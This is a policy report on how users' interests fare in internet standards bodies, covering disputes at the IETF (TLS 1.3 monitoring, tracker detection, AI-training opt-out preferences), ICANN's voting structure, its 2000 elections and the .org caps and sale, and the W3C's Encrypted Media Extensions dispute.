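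The firms and their allies came back with two drafts. The first, in July 2017, described how a server could keep reusing one key under TLS 1.3 so that monitoring equipment could still read the traffic. Opponents argued that the method, though built for data centres, would spread because governments and internet providers would want it too. They could point to RFC 7258 (2014), in which the IETF had agreed that pervasive monitoring is an attack that protocols should resist. At a meeting in Prague, the chairs gauged opinion without counting votes by asking people to hum for or against the idea, and the room was divided. The second draft, which required the browser to opt in, failed to win consensus in London in March 2018. The IETF approved TLS 1.3 that month without either proposal.

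This was a good result for users, although most of them did not know about the dispute. The opponents included Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union, but also cryptographers and engineers from companies that make browsers or run large websites, whose products depend on people trusting encryption. If browser makers had sided with the banks, a few civil society advocates probably could not have stopped them. The need for consensus also favoured the opponents, because the banks needed agreement to add something and the opponents only had to prevent it. The dispute took place before RFC 8890 was published.

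Bank customers had something to lose either way, since the monitoring also protects their accounts. The firms still got some of what they wanted when ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, published a variant with reusable keys in November 2018. ETSI later dropped "TLS" from the name after the IETF objected. A company can use the variant inside its own network, and an ordinary browser can't easily tell if a server reuses its key.

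### Location trackers and domestic violence

Bluetooth tags help people find lost keys and luggage. Passing phones pick up a tag's signal, and the owner sees its location on a map. An abusive partner can hide one in a car and follow the driver. To protect the owner's privacy, tags keep changing the identifier they broadcast, which also makes it harder for a victim's phone to detect that the same tag has been nearby all day. In the early days, a phone might also fail to recognise another company's tag.

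In May 2023, Apple and Google jointly proposed that a tracking tag away from its owner keep one identifier for longer, so that any phone could detect it. The work then moved to an IETF working group on detecting unwanted location trackers. According to Danyliw, engineers and policymakers thought they understood the threat until experts on intimate partner violence joined and "completely changed" the starting point.

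An abuser may live with the victim, know the passcode to the victim's phone and share the car, whereas an engineer might picture a stranger who slips a tag into a handbag. A loud alert can reveal to the abuser that the victim has found the tag, and switching the tag off may provoke an attack. The victim may want to keep it as evidence, or may not have a phone that is safe to use. Jessie Lowell, an advocate at the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, helped write the group's draft on the threats that engineers would have to design for.

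Danyliw has an interest in telling success stories about the IETF, but the draft's list of authors supports this one. Conditions were unusually good. Manufacturers wanted a solution because they already faced bad press and pressure from policymakers. The advocates knew something the engineers needed and could not work out on their own. Victims of domestic violence also had a national organisation with paid staff, unlike people whom a camera picks out of a crowd. Even so, Apple and Google released alerts for each other's phones in May 2024, before the IETF had finished a standard, and an RFC cannot force makers of cheap tags to follow it.

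### The current test: AI Preferences

Websites have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. The IETF's AI Preferences working group is trying to create a standard way for websites to also say how AI companies may use their pages. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces part of the impetus to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable preferences. The signatories include most of the largest American and European makers of AI models, so a voluntary IETF standard could have real influence in Europe. Cooper, a former IETF chair, now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

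The group has struggled to finish its work. The IETF chartered it in January 2025 and expected it to deliver within the year. In June the chairs thought it was nearly done, but a call for final comments in September brought a response they had not anticipated, as they explained in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). That month the IETF moved the deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the group's history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Nottingham, who co-chairs the group, said in IETF minutes (2026) that it had cut many contentious terms from its vocabulary but made little progress between meetings. In April, participants were still reviewing use cases, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). They discussed how private agreements would override a site's general signal, and whether the use cases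 should record the specific reasons for training on content. The August draft of Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft of his own, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It proposes that a site name a purpose, such as AI training, where robots.txt normally names a crawler. Many existing crawlers can already read this format, and publishers could stop updating long lists of crawlers to block. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to support it by 2027, before the working group had considered it. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it may become the de facto standard anyway.

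Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that publishers who use two older markers, NoArchive and NoCache, to keep their pages out of Microsoft's AI will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new signal. Google will also apply the signal to "grounding" in Gemini, where the model uses web pages to support an answer as it writes.

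| Use of a web page | Working group's definition, November 2026 | The four companies' signal |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | Close to settled | Covered |
| Search | Mostly agreed, provisionally | Not covered |
| Use when an AI system answers a question, including grounding | Still in dispute | Outside the draft, though Google will apply the signal to grounding in Gemini |

The signal is useful, and publishers get it sooner than the working group would have delivered it. But its backers chose what it covers. Cooper points out that it has no equivalent for search, although two of the four companies hold almost the entire web search market and could have made it easy to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". A publisher with a good objection can delay a text in the working group but has no way to delay Google and Microsoft outside it.

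Publishers, or others on similar grounds, increasingly raised competition law in the discussions. On 25 November the chairs told the list that sustained arguments about antitrust were out of scope and that they would moderate them. Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, directs people with such concerns to the IETF's lawyers and says the chairs and participants aren't equipped to judge legal claims. That is reasonable for a technical group, which could otherwise spend months on accusations it can't settle. But it also prevents the group from discussing market power at length, even though market power largely explains why four companies' draft matters more than anyone else's.

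Users have advocates in this dispute, but those advocates want different things. Paul Keller, one of the two editors of the vocabulary, works for Open Future, a European non-profit. According to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), the draft grew out of the organisation's own proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sees the IETF's work as a danger to the open web. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) argues that journalists, researchers and watchdogs depend on automated access to public pages. A reader may want newspapers to survive and also want a search tool that can read them, and RFC 8890 offers little help when two interests of the same user conflict. In November 2025 someone submitted a separate draft on how these signals would affect end users. A year later the group had still adopted only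 the vocabulary and the method for attaching it to web pages.

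## Do seats reserved for users work? ICANN

The IETF leaves users to attend meetings and speak for themselves. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit based in California, has tried to guarantee them a role. Since it began in 1998, it has held a worldwide election for board members, set aside votes for non-commercial groups, created an advisory committee for individual users and paid for newcomers to come to its meetings. It also publishes minutes and many transcripts, so outsiders can check some of what these arrangements achieved.

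### What ICANN decides

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A registry runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .org, and keeps the master list of names in it. Registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap sell those names to the public. ICANN decides which new top-level domains to create and who runs them, and signs contracts with registries and registrars. The contracts include rules for situations such as a trademark owner claiming somebody else's domain name.

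Almost everyone online depends on ICANN's decisions, but few people notice them. If a registry with ten million names raises its wholesale price by $1 a year, each holder pays about a dollar more per name and the registry collects an extra $10 million a year. A registry of AI agents that charged for listings could create the same imbalance between a small cost to each user and a large gain for the registry.

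### Votes on the council for generic names

ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops the rules for "generic" domains such as .com and .org, as opposed to country codes such as .fr. Working groups draft a policy, the GNSO's council votes on it, and ICANN's board makes the final decision. ICANN's *GNSO Council* lists 21 members, 20 of whom can vote. The council is divided into two houses.

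| House | Group | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted parties | Registries | 3 |
| Contracted parties | Registrars | 3 |
| Contracted parties | Appointee of ICANN's Nominating Committee | 1 |
| Non-contracted parties | Commercial Stakeholder Group: business users, trademark interests, internet providers | 6 |
| Non-contracted parties | Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group: non-commercial users and non-profit organisations | 6 |
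| Non-contracted parties | Appointee of ICANN's Nominating Committee | 1 |

The Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group has as many votes as the Commercial Stakeholder Group. But most council decisions need a majority in each house, so four of the seven members of the contracted house, which represents registries and registrars, can block a proposal that all 13 members of the other house support. In that 13-member house, the six commercial members and the appointee can outvote the six non-commercial members.

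A policy that passes with a supermajority is harder for the board to reject. A supermajority is two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other. Six contracted votes and the same seven from the other house are enough for a supermajority, even if the whole non-commercial group votes against the policy.

Registries and registrars have a fair argument for their veto, since their contracts bind them to the policies and they have to pay for any changes a policy requires. ICANN describes the structure as a system of checks that stops any one interest from dominating. Its bylaws also limit each company to one officer, director or employee on the council (ICANN, 2018). But the companies that sell domain names can block a policy alone, while non-commercial users need an ally to do so.

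### Users' place on the board

Individual users have a separate body, the At-Large Advisory Committee. Local internet groups in five world regions choose 10 of its 15 members, and the Nominating Committee chooses the rest. The At-Large committee may advise ICANN on any subject, but it can only observe the GNSO council.

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors and four non-voting liaisons. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), the At-Large community nominates one director, and the organisations for generic names, country codes and internet addresses nominate two each. ICANN's president has a seat, and the Nominating Committee fills the other eight.

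Users have more influence over those eight seats than their single director suggests. The Nominating Committee, which fills them, has 15 voting delegates. Users send six, five from the At-Large committee and one from non-commercial users. Registries, registrars and commercial groups also send six. Country-code managers, address registries and the IETF send one each.

ICANN's bylaws require directors to act as individuals in what they believe are ICANN's best interests, not as representatives of the groups that nominated them. The At-Large director can explain how a decision would affect users but can't take instructions from them.

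At-Large members have asked for more seats. *Board seat 15 selection*, a message on one of their mailing lists, cites a review that called for two voting seats. The board compromised by turning a non-voting liaison position into one voting seat, compared with the five directors users had chosen in 2000.

### The election of 2000

ICANN's original plan gave individual users nine board seats, nearly half the total, and technical and commercial interests another nine, according to the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, which observed the vote. In November 1999, the board favoured an indirect election, in which users would choose a council that then chose the directors. Non-profits objected strongly, and the following March the board agreed to let users fill five of their nine seats directly, one for each region.

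Anyone with an email address and a postal address could join for free. To vote, they also had to enter a PIN that ICANN sent by post. ICANN (2000) had hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 members and received more than 158,000 applications. Its servers could not handle the demand, and an unknown number of people never managed to register.

| Region | Members able to vote | Votes | Turnout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
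| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Müller-Maguhn |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach |
| Total | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | |

ICANN's bylaws required board members to come from different regions, and the industry and technical seats had not achieved this, so the user seats had to. One African vote therefore counted for more than 130 votes from Asia and the Pacific. According to the Carter Center, the committee that designed the election had implicitly assumed that later elections for the other four user seats could restore some balance. Those elections could have been worldwide, with every vote counting equally, but ICANN never held them.

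The sharpest contest took place in Asia. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), by ten research teams from around the world, describes it. In May 2000, only 338 people in Japan had registered. Industry and government feared that Japan would lose its only seat on the board, and a new body called the Japan ICANN Forum began a campaign. Many of its member companies emailed employees, first urging them to register and later telling them whom to vote for. A banner on Yahoo Japan also sent people to the campaign's website. By the end of July, Japan had 38,931 registrations.

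Registrations in China rose from 71 to 33,670 in 12 days in July, partly because of a campaign that offered the chance to win a computer. Many of these registrants never activated their membership, perhaps because their PINs did not arrive or they had little interest in ICANN.

Katoh, backed by the Japanese government and several large companies, won 78.4% of the region's votes. Yukika Matsumoto, the candidate of civil-society groups, did not reach the ballot. Self-nominated candidates needed endorsements from 2% of the region's members. The mass registrations had raised that number to 768, and a Taiwanese professor fell three short.

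The Japanese organisers said they had read the rules and found nothing that prohibited what they did. They were probably right about the rules. The study also notes that Japanese employers and unions had commonly told people how to vote in public elections.

Groups other than companies could also mobilise voters. In Germany, the news site Spiegel Online ran a campaign about the election, and hackers and other online communities were unusually well organised. Müller-Maguhn, spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, won the European seat. North Americans chose Auerbach, who became one of the board's most persistent dissenters.

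Voting took a few minutes and cost nothing, so the election removed most of the effort and expense that Olson thought would keep large groups inactive. The largest blocs of votes still went to people who could already reach thousands of others, for example through an employer's mailing list or a popular website. An election makes it easier for users to take part, but someone still has to tell them that it matters.

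### Why ICANN stopped the elections

The observers disagreed with the board on what to do next. The Carter Center called the vote largely open, competitive and transparent, but said the weak registration system made it virtually impossible to judge whether the voter list was sound. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study concluded that better planning could fix many of the faults, and recommended that members elect as many directors as the industry and technical organisations did.

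Wagner (2001), in *ICANN Stifling Public's Voice?*, reported that the final draft from ICANN's own study committee would narrow the electorate to owners of domain names. This would have made voters easier to identify but excluded the many people who use the internet without owning a domain name.

In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued against the whole approach. In his *President's Report* (2002), he complained that debates about process and representation had distracted the organisation from its technical job, and wrote that it had no mandate to invent "new institutions of global democracy". He wanted national governments to nominate a third of a new board, on the grounds that they represent the broad interests of their populations.

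At its meeting in Ghana that March, the board doubted that elections among "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters" would be fair or affordable, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002). The board called instead for a structure built on local internet groups. Campos, an elected director, said that voting without participation was at best a smokescreen.

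Müller-Maguhn asked the board to commit to some way of choosing successors to the five elected directors. His amendment failed by 12 votes to 5. The main resolutions passed by 14 votes to 1. Auerbach voted against, Müller-Maguhn and one other director abstained, and the other three elected directors voted in favour.

The campaign in Japan gave the board good reason to worry about capture. But ICANN could have tried rules on employers' campaigning, better checks on voters or smaller regions. Instead, it gave up on elections and has never held another. The five directors' terms ended in December 2002, and the new At-Large Advisory Committee had no vote on the board. Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform* quotes the campaigner Jamie Love, who said the committee's members would be "a volunteer focus group" for ICANN's staff.

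### Who takes part now

ICANN's *By the Numbers Report* (2026) counts 1,939 attendees at ICANN86, held in Seville in June 2026, of whom 1,374 came in person. Of all attendees, 725 were from Europe, 491 from North America, 390 from Asia and the Pacific, 212 from Africa, and 121 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Sessions averaged 53 people in the room, not counting those watching online.

These figures include ICANN's own staff, support workers and board members, and they don't show how many attendees represented registries, governments or user groups. A reader can't tell what share of attendees spoke for users, whether that share is growing, or whether those people were in the sessions where working groups discussed rules. ICANN probably counts attendees by region because its bylaws require regional balance on the board. Asking on the registration form who paid for the trip would provide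 much of the missing information.

Outside researchers have had to work out who takes part in ICANN's discussions. Kurian and Bopanna of India's Centre for Internet and Society studied five busy ICANN mailing lists from January 2016 to May 2018. They used public declarations of interest and LinkedIn to look up the 75 people who posted most, excluding staff. About 57% came from industry and the technical community, 25% from civil society, 8% from academia and 1% from government. Three-quarters were men. Only 15% were from Asia, which had nearly half the world's internet users, and one was from China.

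Civil society's share, a quarter, is much larger than the 9% in the IETF's survey, but the two figures measure different things. The Indian researchers' lists covered topics on which user groups are likely to be active, such as outreach, ICANN's budget and a review of the At-Large community itself. None of the lists was mainly for drafting rules on domain names. The numbers are also small, with civil society making up about 19 of the 75 people.

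Researchers at the University of Gothenburg surveyed 500 participants from all of ICANN's stakeholder groups. Digital Watch's *Inclusion and legitimacy in multistakeholderism at ICANN* (2019) summarises a presentation of the results by Jan Aart Scholte. More than 70% thought it important that ICANN give every stakeholder the chance to take part in making policy, and 50% felt that it did. Women saw more inequality between the sexes than men did, and younger participants saw more inequality than older ones. People from richer and poorer regions saw about the same amount of inequality between those regions. The survey couldn't include people who had given up on ICANN or never heard of it, so it probably makes ICANN look more open than it is.

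ICANN tries to bring in such people through fellowships, which help newcomers with the cost of attending its meetings. León Sánchez told the same event that he had joined ICANN as a fellow and later reached the board, so the route can work for someone who stays for years. But a fellowship pays for a trip, and most policy work happens on calls and mailing lists between meetings. The EU goes further in standardisation by funding organisations to speak for consumers and workers.

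### Silent seats in one working group

A seat helps absent users only if its holder speaks. George Kirikos, who invests in domain names, checked whether seat holders spoke in a working group on domain names that resemble those of intergovernmental organisations such as the UN. These organisations have legal immunity and wanted a way to recover such names without submitting to national courts. Kirikos feared they could then take names from legitimate owners without consequences.

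*Unbalanced ICANN Working Group Participation Harms Domain Name Owners* (Kirikos, 2021) reports a count of the words in the transcripts of the group's calls. Kirikos commissioned Kevin Ohashi, a web-hosting analyst, to help with the data, and they checked doubtful passages against the recordings. Of the words not spoken by ICANN's staff, the chair spoke 49.8%. The only member Kirikos regarded as a voice for domain owners spoke 5%, and an official from the World Intellectual Property Organization spoke nearly three times as much.

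The non-commercial group had three members on the working group. Two of them attended more than 70% of the meetings and, according to the transcripts, never spoke. The third left after two meetings. The At-Large members barely spoke either.

Kirikos was a party to this dispute. He owns domain names that such rules could affect, and he says ICANN has unfairly banned him from its working groups. Word counts are also a crude measure of influence, because a chair has to run the meeting and a member may settle a point in one sentence. Kirikos concludes that the group was captured, but his data can't establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. His count of silent members is harder to dismiss, and anyone can check it because ICANN publishes the transcripts. The non-commercial members may have agreed with everything or had no view on a narrow subject, but reserving seats for them did not produce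 an argument on behalf of users.

### Whether public comments changed the board's decisions

People without a seat can still send comments. *Public Participation in ICANN*, a 2003 study by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues at Harvard Law School's Berkman Center, examined whether the board had listened to these comments. The team downloaded about 100,000 forum posts and emails, picked four board decisions, classified the comments on each as for or against, and compared them with what the board decided. Other researchers have studied government rule-making in much the same way.

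| Decision | Comments | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| New top-level domains, 2000 | .law: 158 for, 1 against. The winning bid for .biz: 1 for, 4 against | Rejected .law after it failed an initial screening; chose the .biz bid |
| VeriSign's waiting list for expiring names, 2002 | In a sample: 23 for, 205 against | Approved it |
| New operator for .org, 2002 | Internet Society: 4 for, 2 against. A rival bid: 18 for, 0 against | Chose the Internet Society; the rival fell short on technical grounds |
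| ICANN's restructuring, 2002 | The president's plan: 0 for, 46 against | Adopted a revised version |

The researchers found no strong link between what commenters wanted and what the board decided. The advice of ICANN's internal organisations, its staff and hired technical reviewers predicted those decisions better. Of 723 board resolutions, 597 passed without a vote against, and only 10 of the 42 directors who had ever served had voted against any.

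There were good reasons to discount some of the comments. Several bids for new domains attracted fewer than ten comments, so one organised group of friends could have changed the overall balance of opinion. On the main forum, 1% of users wrote 35% of the content, and many of the most frequent posters were trading insults. Some registrars with businesses to protect had urged their supporters to comment on VeriSign's waiting list.

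Public comments had a few effects. ICANN cited them when it turned down a bid for .fin, a domain for banks. The board also credited comments for parts of the revised restructuring, including the At-Large Advisory Committee, although most commenters had wanted to keep elections.

Caslon Analytics' *community participation*, a 2004 profile of ICANN, quotes former ICANN executive Andrew McLaughlin's objection that the online forums the Harvard team studied were "a small and misleading corner of ICANN" and could not support such a broad conclusion. Palfrey and his colleagues had already admitted that their most glaring shortcoming was leaving out the supporting organisations, where much of the policy work takes place.

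The waiting-list decision is the best answer to McLaughlin, because those organisations opposed it too. VeriSign, which runs .com, wanted to sell places in a queue for names that their owners might let lapse. The council for generic names recommended rejecting the idea, and ICANN's top lawyer warned that it might harm legitimate businesses. The board approved it by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, saying it did not want to deny users a potentially useful service. The board may have been right about the service, but objections made in the public forum and through the formal structure did not persuade it.

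### The .org price caps

The Internet Society, a non-profit that also supports the IETF, won the .org domain in 2002, in the case the Harvard team studied. It created another non-profit, Public Interest Registry, to run the domain. Charities, clubs and campaigns came to hold many of the roughly ten million .org names. ICANN's contract limited increases in the registry's wholesale price to 10% a year.

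In March 2019, ICANN proposed to renew the contract without the price cap and received more than 3,000 comments. Ohashi, who later worked on the transcripts for Kirikos, counted them and found about 98% opposed. Commenters saw the cap as protection for customers who couldn't easily move to another domain, such as a charity that had printed its address on every leaflet for 20 years.

ICANN's staff argued that .org should have the standard contract used for newer domains, which did not cap prices, and that competition among more than a thousand domains would restrain prices. The registry would also have to give six months' notice of an increase, and customers could keep the current price by renewing for up to ten years. The notice and renewal terms did protect customers, although a small club might not hear of an increase in time to renew. ICANN signed the contract without the cap on 30 June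 2019.

The seats reserved for users made no difference, because ICANN's staff negotiate these contracts with the registries. The contracts also prevent the GNSO from making policies that limit registry prices. The Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group therefore could not use its six votes on the question that mattered most to many non-profits, and could only comment like everyone else.

Namecheap, a registrar that would have had to pass on any price increase, challenged the decision. ICANN's board rejected its complaint, and the company took the case to an independent review panel. In December 2022, the panel found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws, partly because it had left the decision to staff and discussed it in private. By then the contract was more than three years old. The panel could recommend that the board reconsider price controls, but it could not restore them.

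### The attempt to sell .org

On 13 November 2019, less than five months after the cap ended, the Internet Society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion, and the registry would stop being a non-profit. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, had advised Ethos, which added to the suspicion.

The Internet Society had a reasonable case for selling. It depended on one domain for most of its income, and the sale would have given it an endowment to support its work indefinitely. It also said Ethos would invest in the registry and keep it true to its purpose. Opponents expected Ethos to recover the price, more than a billion dollars, from non-profits. They also feared a commercial owner would be more willing to suspend the websites of groups that powerful people disliked.

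The Electronic Frontier Foundation and NTEN, an American association for people who manage technology at non-profits, helped lead a campaign against the sale. Hundreds of organisations joined it, and members of the US Congress wrote letters of concern. In February 2020, Ethos offered to write limits into the contract. Price rises would average no more than 10% a year until 2027, and a new council could veto some changes to the registry's policies on censorship and personal data.

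ICANN could intervene because its contract with the registry required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Failing to respond in time would count as consent, so opponents needed ICANN's board to refuse, whereas opponents of the banks' proposals in the TLS dispute had only to prevent an agreement.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had authority over ICANN because it is a California public benefit corporation. In January 2020, he demanded documents about the sale. On 15 April, he wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse, citing the registry's loss of non-profit status, the debt it would take on and the lack of information about Ethos and its investors. He added that his office might take further action. ICANN had been due to decide within days but postponed the decision.

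On 30 April, the board refused consent. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that had to serve its investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would have to repay. It also doubted that the proposed council would be independent enough to protect .org's users.

The board made the decision using its power under the contract. It is harder to establish how much Becerra's letter contributed. The board had already asked Ethos many questions and extended its deadline several times, so it might have refused anyway. But it refused 15 days after the letter, for several of the same reasons. Approving the sale would also have been risky for directors after the official who supervised their corporation had told them in writing to stop it.

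The price caps offer a rough comparison. Both decisions concerned the same domain, came before the same board less than a year apart, and drew overwhelming public objection. No outside official with power over ICANN intervened over the caps, and ICANN removed them. A billion-dollar sale to a private equity firm is also much easier to explain to a journalist than a clause in a registry contract, and it gave large non-profits, which had legal staff and public reputations, a reason to organise. But those non-profits had no vote on the sale, and a board sympathetic to it could have ignored them as it had ignored commenters before.

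Becerra's intervention protected charities around the world, although he answered only to California voters. He could act because ICANN had chosen a legal form that made it accountable to him. A trade association or company running a similar registry might have had no such supervisor.

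## What happened when user advocates lost at the W3C?

The charities that fought the sale of .org had no vote on it, but user advocates can vote at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers. A digital rights group that pays its dues has one vote, the same as Google. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) led an appeal against a W3C standard for playing copy-protected video, and lost by 108 votes to 57.

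### How the W3C works

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded the W3C in 1994. It had 475 member organisations in July 2017, according to *Encrypted Media Extensions a W3C Recommendation* (2017), a report on the dispute by the Linux news site LWN. It had 335 in January 2026, according to W3C's *Who we are*. Members' dues cover well over half of its operating costs and vary with each member's revenue and country.

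| Member billed in dollars | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Company with revenue of $1 billion or more | $77,000 |
| Company with revenue of $50 million to $500 million | $25,000 |
| Smaller company, non-profit or public agency in a rich country | $7,900 |
| Company or non-profit in a rich country with ten or fewer employees, little revenue and no recent membership | $2,250 |
| Small company or non-profit in a lower-middle-income country such as India | $1,905 |
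| Small company or non-profit in a low-income country | $953 |

The W3C charged these rates for memberships starting in July 2024, and the examples in its *Membership Fees* were the same in April 2026. A company with $1 billion in revenue spends less than 0.01% of it on dues, while a consumer group with a $400,000 budget would spend almost 2%, before paying anyone to do the work.

Each W3C member appoints one person to the Advisory Committee, which reviews proposals for new working groups and the standards they produce. Members can also place people in the working groups, alongside staff and invited experts. W3C discussions of protocols for AI agents take place in community groups, which anyone may join but which can't issue standards.

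Members therefore have equal votes, but some send far more people than others. *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) analysed the W3C's records from July 2024 and found 303 members with at least one person in a group. Of these, 127 (42%) were companies with more than 250 employees, and they supplied 69% of all members' representatives. Google had 693 representatives, three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. In the groups that require membership or an invitation, 20 organisations held half the places.

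The researchers used a language model to sort members by type, and it correctly classified 87% of the 60 they checked by hand. They also note that most members concentrate on one subject, so a small organisation can matter a lot in a small group. But the largest companies concentrate most on browser standards.

Anyone who can't accept a decision may file a formal objection, which the W3C must answer. Until 2023 the Director answered objections, and Berners-Lee held that post from the start. Halpin (2017), in *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM*, calls this "a sort of parliamentary monarchy". Members advised and voted, but the Director decided whether there was consensus and what to do if there was not.

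A W3C Council has since taken over the Director's job of ruling on objections, so no single person now has that power. The Council combines the W3C's staff leadership with the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, both partly elected by members. The W3C lists ten completed cases. The Council overruled the objectors in five and upheld an objection in one. In three others, its potential members unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation without a full hearing, and in the last they passed the decision to the chief executive. Objectors still seem to lose most of the time.

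### What Encrypted Media Extensions does

Film studios usually insist that streaming companies use digital rights management (DRM), which is software that lets a customer watch a film but not copy it. In the early 2010s, this generally meant installing a plug-in such as Adobe's Flash or Microsoft's Silverlight. Plug-ins had wide access to the computer, and attackers often exploited flaws in them. Netflix, then a new member of the W3C, proposed an alternative in 2012 called Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). It works like this:

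1. A web page loads an encrypted video, and the browser detects that it needs a key.
2. The page's code asks the browser for a particular content decryption module (CDM), the component that will unlock the video.
3. The CDM produces a request for a licence, and the page sends it to the video company's server.
4. The server checks that the viewer is entitled to watch, for example by having a subscription, and returns a licence with the keys.
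5. The CDM decrypts the video for as long as the licence allows.

EME standardises the messages between the page, the browser and the CDM, but not the CDM itself. Google makes a CDM called Widevine, which Chrome and Firefox use. Microsoft makes PlayReady, and Apple makes FairPlay. All three are closed, because someone who could read and alter the code might be able to copy the films.

The W3C therefore maintained that EME was not a DRM standard. Halpin, a computer scientist who resigned from the W3C's staff over EME, could see no use for it other than DRM. The standard requires browsers to support one simple scheme, Clear Key, that needs no closed CDM. But Clear Key leaves the keys exposed, so studios don't rely on it. A small browser maker can implement the whole standard and still need a licence from one of its largest competitors to play a Netflix film.

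### Why the EFF asked for a promise not to sue

Many countries prohibit bypassing DRM, even for an otherwise legal purpose. The US rule is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, and European and Canadian laws contain similar rules. A reporter who quotes a film in a review may be within copyright law but break section 1201 by unlocking the file to get the clip.

Security researchers often have to take software apart to find its flaws. Section 1201 has exceptions for them, but Halpin explains that they can lose this protection if they publish their findings in a way that might help people infringe copyright. The safest course is to tell only the manufacturer, which may then do nothing. In 2002, Hewlett-Packard sent a letter using the law to threaten Snosoft, a group that had revealed a flaw in Hewlett-Packard's software. The company soon backed down, but other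 researchers had already seen the letter.

People who adapt video for disabled viewers run a similar risk. The EFF gave the example of software that scans a streaming catalogue for strobe effects and warns viewers with photosensitive epilepsy. A fairly simple program could check every film, which no group of volunteers could do, but it would need permission to read the decrypted pictures. The EFF also mentioned shifting a video's colours for colour-blind viewers. EME allows for existing captions and descriptions, but a program that creates new ones may have to bypass the CDM.

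The EFF had joined the W3C to fight EME and failed to stop the work. In January 2016, it offered to withdraw its opposition in exchange for a covenant. Everyone in the working group would promise never to sue under laws like section 1201 over bypassing an implementation of EME, publishing a version that didn't comply with the standard, or revealing a vulnerability. Companies would keep their other legal rights, including the right to sue for copyright infringement. The W3C already had a precedent, since companies that join a working group must license the relevant patents to everyone free of charge.

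The W3C set up a task force, whose members exchanged hundreds of emails over several months. Doctorow (2016), who represented the EFF, wrote that Berners-Lee then had three options: make a covenant a condition of renewing the group's charter, make it a condition of publishing the final standard, or let the group continue without one. Berners-Lee chose the third.

Members' views of the covenant are still in dispute. The W3C said that year that a large majority of members wanted neither the covenant as written nor a slightly different version that another member proposed. It mentioned in passing that the text "they voted on" was not the one the EFF had published. The EFF maintained that nobody ever formally asked the membership, and Halpin says the same. Both accounts could be true if the W3C took an informal poll but never held a binding vote. Outsiders can't check, because Advisory Committee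 discussions are confidential.

Another weakness of the covenant was that it would have bound only participants in the working group, who, Berners-Lee observed, were not necessarily the companies most likely to sue. A film studio that stayed out would have kept all its rights. But Google and Microsoft were both in the group, and a promise from them not to sue would have covered researchers who attacked their modules.

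### The case for publishing

Berners-Lee explained his reasons in *On EME in HTML5*, a February 2017 W3C blog post. He argued that the W3C had no power to forbid DRM, and that if it refused to endorse EME, browser makers would develop the same thing elsewhere or studios would move viewers to apps and set-top boxes. He thought the useful question was which way of showing protected films treated viewers best, and that the answer was the web.

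| How the film reaches the viewer | What the distributor can learn, in Berners-Lee's account |
|---|---|
| DVD or Blu-ray disc | Nothing |
| Web page using EME | That the viewer unlocked the film; the browser can limit what else the DRM code reports |
| App on a closed system such as an iPhone | Exactly how and where the viewer watches, and any other data the viewer lets the app see |
| App on a more open system such as Android or a Mac | The same, and possibly more if the app abuses its access |
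| Set-top box or games console | Everything the viewer does on that device, but nothing from the viewer's computer |

His argument for EME's privacy depended on "sandboxing", in which the browser runs the DRM code in a confined space where it can do little damage. He admitted that the EME specification did not define how much protection the sandbox must give, although Firefox and Chrome already used one. He also agreed with many criticisms of DRM, including that it prevents fair use and backups, that it could leave future historians without a readable copy of a film, and that section 1201 puts innocent researchers at risk. He thought the remedy was to change the law.

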